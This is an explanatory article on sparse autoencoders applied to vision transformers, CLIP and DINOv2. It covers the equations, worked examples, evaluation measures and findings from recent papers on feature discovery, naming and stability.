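# Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers and CLIP: how features are found, named and tested, and how many have no name

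## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a vision model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that rewrites the internal activations of another network as sums of a few learned directions. When a vision model processes an image, each of its layers produces vectors of several hundred numbers, and a single number rarely means anything to a person. An SAE trained on a large sample of these vectors learns thousands of directions, only a few of which are active for any one vector. Many of these directions respond to something recognisable. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) show directions that respond to blue feathers, sand and crashed vehicles in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They gave the SAE no list of things to look for, whereas some other methods start with concepts chosen in advance.

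In 1997 Olshausen and Field asked whether the first stage of the visual cortex codes images sparsely, and in 2013 Makhzani and Frey trained sparse autoencoders to represent images. Interpretability researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to language models and, from about 2024, to vision models. Most of the work on vision models is on vision transformers.

### How a vision transformer represents an image

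*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a design made for text to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches and handles them roughly as a language model handles words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-pixel square with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns the values into a vector of $D$ numbers, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position to produce a patch token. The model also uses a CLS token (short for "class"), a vector that starts out identical for every image and gathers information about the whole picture as it passes through the model. The Base version uses $D = 768$, the Large version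 1,024 and the Huge version 1,280.

All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the Base version. Layer $\ell$ changes the set of vectors $z$ in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is a normalisation. MSA is multi-head self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all tokens. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each token separately. The plus sign in both lines is the important part for SAEs, because it means that a layer computes an update and adds it to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and usually attach SAEs to it, although some train them on the output of the MLP instead. By the later layers, attention has mixed the tokens many times, so the vector at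 a given patch can carry information from elsewhere in the image.

### Supervised models, CLIP and DINOv2

The architecture leaves open what the vectors encode. That depends on the training objective, and three kinds of objective recur in the SAE literature.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models with class labels. A classifier uses the final CLS token to predict the image's class from a fixed set, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Only information that helps separate those classes lowers the training loss.

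CLIP, the work of Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaces the class labels with captions. The OpenAI team collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained two networks together, an image encoder (a ViT in some versions) and a text encoder. A linear projection at the end of each encoder maps its output into a common space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model computes a similarity between every image vector $I_i$ and every text vector $T_j$,

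$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\,\frac{\langle I_i, T_j\rangle}{\lVert I_i\rVert\,\lVert T_j\rVert},$$

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and $t$ is a learned scale. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first logarithm trains the model to pick the right text for each image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for each text. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. After training, CLIP can classify an image without further examples by encoding phrases such as "a photo of a tabby cat" and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the image's vector. Because words and images share a space, CLIP is also attractive for naming SAE directions. However, the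 residual stream comes before the projection into that space, so a direction found there is not yet a direction in the shared space.

DINOv2 is trained on images alone, without text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, and that a model guided by them may lose pixel-level detail. They trained on 142 million images, selected from a much larger web collection for their similarity to several curated datasets. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. Each turns its CLS token into a probability distribution over learned prototypes, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and the loss $-\sum p_t \log p_s$ pulls the student's distribution towards the teacher's. A second loss of the same form compares the two networks at patches that are masked for the student. The teacher's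 weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. Because DINOv2 is trained without text, an SAE on it has no matching text encoder to help name its directions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to interpret any of these models would be to examine one neuron at a time, and sometimes this works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the image classifier InceptionV1, where many neurons in the early layers respond to one clear property, such as a curve. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of content. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports an early suspicion that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

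CLIP has polysemantic neurons too. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) compares the images that most strongly activate some of CLIP's neurons with those that most strongly activate some SAE units. The neurons' images were a jumble, while the SAE units' images showed blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and written text. The researchers had picked these units because they tracked exactly those attributes, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

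Individual coordinates are even harder to interpret in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers with a privileged basis, where something in the architecture makes individual coordinates special, from layers without one. An MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis because a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could apply an invertible linear map to it and undo the map in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates but not the model's behavior. There is then no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything, and one has to find any meaningful directions another way.

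The linear representation hypothesis is that such directions exist. In Elhage and colleagues' version, a network's activations break up into features that can be understood independently, and each feature $f_i$ has a direction $W_i$. An activation is then a weighted sum of these directions, $x_{f_1}W_1 + x_{f_2}W_2 + \dots$ The features may be complicated functions of the image, since only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear.

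Under the superposition hypothesis, the sum also runs over more features than the vector has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours seem slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 shows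 up at strength 0.31 on each neighbour. A non-linear step can filter this out as long as the neighbours are seldom active at the same time.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the argument for superposition assumes that features are sparse and that the network can tolerate some interference between them. Rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons because, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains, a layer that carries more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features.

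Both hypotheses remain unproven. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they could have another cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arise as a by-product of regularisation and noise during training. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) lists papers that dispute that hypothesis, arguing that some concepts occupy subspaces of several dimensions or curved surfaces, which no single direction captures.

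### The equations

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. That is what an SAE attempts. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ hidden units, called latents. The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder computes an activation value for each latent and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those values:

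$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,a_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what latent $i$ detects. The vector $a_i$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction, its atom. The atoms together form the dictionary, and they are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix. The vector $b$ is an offset common to all inputs, and $c$ holds one further learned offset for each latent. Training minimises

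$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the activation values of all latents and so pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Stevens and colleagues rescale every atom to length 1 after each training step. Without a rule like this, training could reduce the penalty without setting more latents to zero, since halving every activation value and doubling every atom leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

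Their SAE for CLIP takes patch tokens from layer 11 of a 12-layer ViT with $d = 768$ and has 24,576 latents, an expansion factor of 32. They trained it on 100 million activation vectors, fewer than half of the roughly 235 million patch tokens that ImageNet's 1.2 million training images yield. Its two weight matrices alone contain about 38 million parameters, compared with 86 million in the whole ViT-Base model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe.

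The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of an activation value as well as for its presence, so it shrinks every value towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))$$

The decoder is unchanged, and the loss reduces to $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly. Other designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

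### An example in two dimensions

For example, suppose an autoencoder has $d = 2$, $k = 1$ and three atoms of length 1, which are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It has no offset, and its encoder's rows equal the atoms, so each latent's value before TopK is the dot product of its atom with the input.

For the input $(1.2, 1.6)$, the three values are 1.2, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$. TopK keeps only the largest, so the code is $(0, 0, 2)$. The decoder returns $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is the input.

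For the input $(1.2, 1.9)$, the latent values are 1.2, 1.9 and 2.24. The third is again the largest, so the decoder uses only that one and returns $(1.344, 1.792)$. The squared error is $0.144^2 + 0.108^2 = 0.0324$. The squared length of the input is 5.05, so the reconstruction leaves about 0.6% of it unexplained.

With this encoder, adding a second latent increases the error. For $k = 2$ the code becomes $(0, 1.9, 2.24)$, and the reconstruction overshoots to $(1.344, 3.692)$ because the second and third atoms point in similar directions and the encoder counts the shared part twice. The code $(0, 0.3, 2)$ would rebuild the input perfectly, but an encoder can produce it only if its rows differ from the atoms and correct for the overlap. This is a small example of interference, which is one reason SAEs learn the encoder and decoder as separate matrices.

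The example also shows the shrinkage. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, the best code for $(1.2, 1.6)$ is $(0, 0, 1.9)$ instead of $(0, 0, 2)$, because lowering the third entry by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error but takes 0.02 off the penalty.

### What the basic measures count

L0 is the number of latents with a non-zero value for a given input, usually averaged over many inputs. In a TopK SAE, L0 equals $k$, except in rare cases where one of the $k$ largest values is not positive. In an L1-trained SAE, L0 results from training, which is why Stevens and colleagues train with L1 but use L0 to choose between models.

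The fraction of variance unexplained compares the squared reconstruction error, averaged over many inputs, with the error one would make by always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. The 0.6% in the example is the same ratio for one vector, taking the mean to be zero. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$.

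Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other. Joseph and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP ViT-B/32, a model with 768 dimensions and 32-pixel patches. The table gives their results for the MLP output of layer 5, counting from 0, with explained variance converted to FVU.

| L1 coefficient | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 368 | 23.2% |
| 0.00008 | 507 | 19.0% |
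| 0.00005 | 930 | 11.8% |
| 0.00001 | 1,841 | 1.7% |

The last row looks best but is probably the least informative. Any vector in 768 dimensions can be written exactly as a weighted sum of 768 independent directions, so an SAE that uses 1,841 latents per token has more than enough to rebuild its input, whatever its atoms are. Gao and colleagues likewise note that reconstruction in language models becomes trivial as $k$, the number of active latents, approaches the dimension of the activation. The much sparser TopK SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on the residual stream, with $k = 64$, left between 17% and 32% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

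A low FVU does not guarantee that the rest of the model works as before, and the missing variance appears to matter more in some layers than in others. When Joseph and colleagues replaced the MLP output of layer 1 with reconstructions from an SAE with an FVU of 18%, the model's cross-entropy loss rose from 3.41 to 4.52. At layer 5, an SAE with a higher FVU of 23% raised the loss only from 3.41 to 3.47.

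A dead latent has stopped activating. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training gives it no signal to recover. The cut-off is a convention. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, while *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) counts training steps. In SAEs trained on language models, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer atoms in use than its nominal size.

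A dense latent has the opposite fault: it activates on a large share of all inputs. With $k = 64$ and 49,152 latents, the average latent is active on 0.13% of tokens, so one active on half of them is far outside the normal range. Gao and colleagues saw latents become dense as L0 approached the activation's dimension.

### No term for human concepts

Every term in these losses concerns either the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ or the amount of activity in $z$, and none depends on whether a person could say what a latent responds to. A latent's feature is the pattern in images that activates it, whether or not anyone can describe that pattern. A concept is something people can recognise and describe, such as "striped". A label is a word someone attaches to a latent as a claim about its feature.

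Suppose the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example tracked stripes and the second tracked the colour yellow. A person would describe the input $(1.2, 1.6)$ with two concepts, which corresponds to the code $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$. The TopK SAE with $k = 1$ cannot produce that code. The L1 penalty favours $(0, 0, 2)$, whose values sum to 2 rather than 2.8. If stripes and yellow occur together often enough in this proportion, training favours an atom for the combination, whether or not people have a word for it.

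An SAE can score better on its training objective without its features matching human concepts any better. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent ($k = 1$) could reconstruct perfectly by placing an atom near every possible activation, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Chiaburu and colleagues write that three conditions SAE designers commonly aim for (more atoms than dimensions, atoms at nearly right angles, and few active latents) are "at most necessary but not sufficient" for a dictionary of human concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, likewise hold that researchers cannot assume a match with human concepts from the architecture or from good reconstruction, and have to test for it.

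A latent without a name is not necessarily a failure of the method. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining a feature as the presence of a concept that people understand. They gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it had found a chemical structure useful for its predictions, people might well not understand that structure at first. An SAE could recover such a feature correctly even if its users had no name for it.

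## Which activations are decomposed, and what do the features show?

Researchers can attach an SAE to a vision transformer at many points. They choose a layer and a kind of token before training, and that choice limits what any latent can respond to.

### Image-level and patch-level sites

CLIP compares the final image embedding with captions. An SAE trained on this embedding breaks down exactly what the comparison uses, and researchers can compare its atoms directly with text vectors. However, each image has only one such embedding, so a latent for umbrellas can indicate that a picture contains an umbrella but not where it is. The CLS token at an earlier layer has the same limitation, though it is also available in models without a text encoder.

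An SAE trained on patch tokens produces a separate code for every patch, so shading each patch by a latent's activation value gives a map of where the latent fires. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the CLS token alone and another on all 197 tokens. Both used layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, and the same L1 coefficient. The SAE trained on all tokens gives a more detailed map, but its codes were much less sparse, with an average of about 149 active latents per token compared with about 25 for the CLS token alone.

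The features also vary with layer depth. The same researchers trained SAEs at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and looked at one patch in a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge. The most active latents responded to the bridge as an object at layer 11 and to its triangular shape at layers 5 and 8. The researchers found the top latents at layer 2 harder to interpret, because these seemed to depend on the content of the single patch. This is only one photo, but the result fits with attention gradually mixing tokens.

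### The first attempts in 2024

Hugo Fry published one of the first SAEs for a vision transformer in April 2024, trained on CLS token activations from CLIP ViT-L/14 for ImageNet images. Lim and colleagues, who use Fry's SAE as their baseline, list 26 active latents per image and a drop in CLIP's contrastive loss from 1.895 to 1.775 when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The drop is surprising because an imperfect reconstruction should raise the loss. A plausible explanation is that ImageNet covers much less than the web images CLIP was trained on, so the SAE kept what distinguishes ImageNet images and dropped much of the rest, in which case its dictionary would partly describe ImageNet.

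*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2024, used broader data. The release contains eight SAEs for different layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, each with 65,536 latents, 32 of them active per token. Each SAE was trained on 1.2 billion tokens, including patch tokens, from 4.5 million web images. Layer 20 of the model's 24 layers scored highest on an automatic test of monosemanticity, although earlier work had more often used layer 22. Tokens near the edge of the picture were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because the main object is usually there. The developers wrote that they had not demonstrated anything "to a high degree of rigor".

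### From patches to images and classes

Lim and colleagues (ICLR 2025) apply PatchSAE, their patch-level SAE, to the residual stream after layer 11. It has 49,152 latents, an expansion factor of 64. They trained it with an L1 penalty on 2.6 million ImageNet samples.

A patch-level code is very detailed, and most questions about a model concern whole images or classes. The researchers therefore count patches. Let $z_{ij}(s)$ be the activation value of latent $s$ at token $j$ of image $i$. The latent counts as active if this value exceeds 0.2, and its score for the image is the number of tokens where it is active:

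$$m_i(s) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\left[z_{ij}(s) > 0.2\right]$$

Adding these scores over all images of a class $C$ gives the class profile, $m_C(s) = \sum_{i \in C} m_i(s)$, and adding them over a dataset gives a dataset profile. This method is biased towards things that take up much of the image. A latent that fires weakly on 120 patches of grass scores 40 times as high as one that fires strongly on three patches of beak, even if the beak identifies the bird.

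To find out what a latent responds to, the researchers look at the images with the highest scores, which they call reference images. They also calculate the latent's label entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is class $c$'s share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is zero when all the activation comes from one class and rises as more classes contribute. A latent for dogs would have fairly high entropy because ImageNet has many breeds, and so would a latent for the colour blue. To tell such cases apart, they also measure how far apart the classes are in ImageNet's label hierarchy. Dog breeds are close together, while blue objects can come from anywhere in the hierarchy.

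Some latents are easy to describe. In two photos of hens with different backgrounds, the same latent was active on the patches that showed the hen, while latents for yellow and for a net were active in only one of the photos. One latent responds to the printed word "MILK". Another responds to Christmas decorations and also to the word "Christmas", and a third responds to written greetings such as "hello" and "welcome". CLIP was trained on images with captions, which may be why a written word and the thing it stands for can activate the same latent.

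Reference images can also mislead, because every latent has a highest-scoring image in every dataset. Lim and colleagues looked in other datasets for the reference images of a latent for hockey or skating. Among photos of food, these included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. Among flowers and pets, the images had no clear connection with skating and the latent's average activation was low, so low activation is a warning sign. Within ImageNet, too, the researchers could not interpret many latents that fired rarely, weakly and across many classes.

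They then tested whether the latents matter for classification. CLIP reached 68.25% accuracy on ImageNet without further training when it used its original activations, and 64.82% when PatchSAE's output replaced them. With every latent switched off, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. PatchSAE's output had slightly improved the contrastive loss, from 1.96 to 1.89, even though it lowered accuracy. Removing the latents most typical of an image's class lowered accuracy sharply, whereas removing the same number of random latents, or latents common across the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large.

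This shows that the class-typical latents carry information about the class. The opposite test, keeping only those latents, is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the latents using the correct class, so the selection itself gives the model part of the answer.

### What changes when CLIP is adapted to a task

Lim and colleagues studied what changes inside CLIP when it improves at a particular task. They adapted it with MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen and adds a few learned tokens to both the image and text encoders. With adaptation, the image encoder might learn to detect features it had missed, or the features it already had might be connected to the right classes.

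Because the weights stay the same, one SAE can be applied to the model before and after adaptation. For each class in 11 datasets, the researchers compared the two profiles and counted the latents that were prominent in both, only the original model, or only the adapted one. The table shows the average counts per class for six of the datasets, covering the classes MaPLe was trained on.

| Dataset | Prominent before and after | Newly prominent | No longer prominent | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
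|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 10.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| StanfordCars | 11.18 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

In the most striking case, Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while almost nothing changed among the prominent latents. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly remaps existing concepts to classes. PatchSAE uses activations from layer 11, so if the features there stay the same, the improvement has to come from a later stage, such as the last layer of the image encoder or the text vectors representing the classes.

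EuroSAT is the exception, with about four newly prominent latents per class. Its satellite images look unlike most of ImageNet, and the researchers found that some of the new latents matched the classes well. But on the EuroSAT classes held back from MaPLe's training, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 55.8% even though 2.3 latents per class became newly prominent.

However, the method probably underestimates change. An SAE trained on the original CLIP has latents only for what that model represents, so a new direction that appears during adaptation would end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues partly checked this by training another SAE on a version of MaPLe adapted to ImageNet, and the masking results were similar. But they did not do this for each of the other datasets, and ImageNet is where one would least expect new features. The profiles also ignore how strongly a latent fires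 once it passes the threshold. "Mostly remapping" is a reasonable summary for prompt-based adaptation of this kind, but it may not hold for fine-tuning that changes the weights.

### What DINOv2's features do for different tasks

CLIP's training captions might explain why so many of its features match words. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, which was trained without captions. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on activations from the Base version of the model, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. With an average of only eight latents active per token, the SAE explains more than 88% of the variance. They used all 261 tokens from each image: 256 patch tokens, the CLS token and four register tokens. Registers are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and that the model can use to store information about the whole image.

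People usually apply DINOv2 to a task by training a linear probe, a single layer of weights on top of its activations. This makes it easy to calculate how much each latent contributes. If the probe computes a score $w \cdot x$ and the SAE rebuilds $x$ as $\sum_i z_i a_i$, then

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot a_i).$$

Fel and colleagues define a latent's importance as its average activation multiplied by $w \cdot a_i$, the dot product of the probe's weights and the latent's atom. A latent is important if it is active often or strongly and its atom points in a direction the probe uses. They calculated this for classification, segmentation (labeling each pixel by object type) and depth estimation.

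Classification drew on a wide range of latents and the other two tasks on much narrower groups, partly because a classifier with 1,000 classes has more outputs. The 50 most important latents for segmentation all fired along the outlines of things, such as animal ears, the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. The name "border" would fit all of them, but it wouldn't explain how they differ.

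To study depth, the researchers altered images in five ways, such as blurring them or warping their perspective, and recorded which latents changed. They found three main groups of latents. One responded to converging lines, another to shadows and soft gradients of light, and the third to sudden changes between fine and coarse texture. All three cues help people judge distance with one eye. Many latents reacted to several alterations and didn't fit neatly into any group.

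Hundreds of latents fired only on register tokens. They responded to properties of the whole picture, including motion blur, lighting style, wide-angle lens distortion, and caustics (the bright patterns light makes after passing through water). An SAE trained only on patches would miss them. Only one latent fired exclusively on the CLS token, and it did so for every image, so it probably just marks that token as CLS.

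Three latents were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the picture. They carried information that every patch token needs, although dense latents like these can look like a training failure.

### Where a latent fires and what it depends on

Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that they call "Elsewhere" and whose meaning they describe as "not the object, but the object exists". For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents fired all over the picture except on the animal. It stopped firing when the researchers removed the animal from the image, so it was not simply detecting background.

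To check this, they ran the model and the SAE 8,000 times on an image, hiding random parts of it each time, and recorded the latent's activation. For each location, they averaged the activation over the runs in which that location was visible. The animal's location affected the activation most, even though the latent was inactive there.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a learned form of negation. A simpler explanation may be that the SAE can use only about eight latents per token. Attention can spread the information that there is a rabbit to every patch, but on the rabbit itself, latents for ears and fur may use up that limit, leaving no room for a general "rabbit present" latent. The experiment shows that the latent depends on the animal, but not which explanation is right.

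In patch-level SAEs, a map of activation values shows where a latent fires, but people readily take it to show what the latent is about. For an "Elsewhere" latent that fires on the grass around a rabbit, such a map would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by the grass. Lim and colleagues use their activation maps as segmentation masks, which works for the hen but isn't safe in general. To find out what a latent is about, one has to change parts of the image and see whether the latent responds.

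### How well the linear picture fits

The atoms in the dictionary learned from DINOv2 were spread much less evenly than a nearly ideal arrangement, or even than random directions. Many formed clusters, especially those that mattered for the same task. If DINOv2 stored its features as the superposition hypothesis suggests, one might expect the atoms to spread out to interfere as little as possible. In the nearly ideal arrangement, which Fel and colleagues calculated for comparison, every pair of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions is at least 86 degrees apart.

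Some pairs of atoms pointed in almost opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. An SAE's activation values can't be negative, so it needs two atoms to cover both ends of one axis. Counting them as two separate features would hide this connection.

These findings fit poorly with the idea of nearly independent directions, but they don't refute it. As the researchers note, activations vary more in some directions than in others, and an SAE that minimises squared error will place more atoms in the directions that vary most. Their SAE also required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, which may make atoms more alike. So some of the clustering could come from the SAE and its data rather than from how DINOv2 organises features.

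Stronger evidence comes from analyzing the tokens without an SAE. Within one image, the patch tokens lie close to a low-dimensional surface and change smoothly across each object. This remained true after Fel and colleagues removed the part of each vector that encodes position.

They propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In this account a token's vector is a sum of mixtures. One mixture might place the token among animals, mostly at "rabbit", another among colours, near "brown", and another among textures, near "fluffy". Formally,

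$$x = \sum_{g \in S}\sum_j \alpha_{gj}\,v_{gj}, \qquad \alpha_{gj} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{gj} = 1,$$

where $S$ is a small set of active groups and the vectors $v_{gj}$ are the landmarks, or archetypes, in group $g$. In an SAE, the activation value of a "rabbit" latent can grow without limit. Here the weights within a group have a fixed total, so a token can only become more of a rabbit by becoming less of some other animal. A concept is then a region around a landmark instead of a direction.

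The idea has a basis in how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds these outputs together. But those vectors depend on the image being processed, while the hypothesis requires landmarks that belong to the layer as a whole. The residual stream also contains the outputs of the MLPs, which the argument doesn't cover.

In the main experimental test, mixtures of ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens with less error than the SAE. The comparison favours the archetypes because they are fitted to each image separately, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. If their account is right, the activations of one layer would not be enough to determine the groups uniquely without information from earlier layers.

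### When features appear during training

A dictionary for a finished model can't show how its features developed. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small ViT on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and fitted SAEs to its layers at many points during training. The model has 12 layers and vectors of 192 numbers, and each SAE has 960 latents. They used only the CLS token, because information about the whole image can leak into patch tokens and make it hard to say what a patch-level latent represents, as with "elsewhere" latents.

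Separately trained SAEs number their latents differently, so the researchers needed a way to recognise the same feature at another layer or epoch. They applied the original SAE to the other activations and measured how closely the latent's new ranking of the test images correlated with its original ranking. They also searched the other SAE for the latent whose ranking correlated best with the original. They used the higher of the two correlations as the similarity score.

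From these scores they calculated the average layer at which each feature was detectable in each epoch. They defined a feature as migrating if this average moved by more than one layer between the start and end of the period in which it was active. They excluded features spread over many layers.

Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and usually towards earlier layers. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any point. In the parts of the network with the most movement, features shifted by an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. Deep layers settled first, and early layers never became as stable. This suggests that the network often computes something in a deeper layer at first, then computes it in an earlier layer as training continues.

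The features also became more closely tied to ImageNet's classes. In a sample of active latents from epoch 1, 70 of 825 responded mainly to a single class. By epoch 300, 461 of 1,406 did, or about a third. Another 42 responded to a small family of related classes. The remaining 903 included some that responded to visual patterns shared by unrelated classes and some that the researchers couldn't interpret. One feature that they followed from epoch 1 onwards responded to tube-like objects, which people can easily see but ImageNet has no class for.

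These results come from one small supervised model, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Their matching method also tends to inflate match scores, since it takes the best of 960 candidates and then the higher of two scores. It can also miss features. If a later SAE splits one feature between two latents, the original may seem to fade even though the model still represents it. It is unknown whether features in CLIP or DINOv2 develop in the same way.

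## Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Each dictionary described so far comes from one training run of one SAE design. A run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and the designer chooses how many latents to train and how to limit their activity. If a second run gave a different dictionary, the latents in the first would still respond to the same images as before, but it would be less clear that the vision model itself is organised around those features.

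### How the designs differ

While a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token, BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, with an average of $k$ per token. With $k = 64$ and 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 262,144 highest scores in the batch, so a patch of a crowded street can use more latents than a patch of clear sky. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

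JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. With $\theta = 0.5$, a score of 0.6 stays at 0.6. An ordinary ReLU could also zero out scores below 0.5 if 0.5 were subtracted first, but that would reduce 0.6 to 0.1.

Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained one with 16,384 latents, 512 of them in the first group. The SAE reconstructs the activation from the first group alone, from the first two groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss combines the errors from all these reconstructions.

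Matching pursuit replaces the single pass through the encoder with a loop. It picks the atom with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ overshot on the input $(1.2, 1.9)$ because it counted the overlap between two similar atoms twice. Matching pursuit also starts with the atom $(0.6, 0.8)$, at strength 2.24, which leaves a remainder of $(-0.144, 0.108)$. The atom $(0, 1)$ then gets a value of 0.108 instead of 1.9, and the squared error drops from 3.23 to 0.02.

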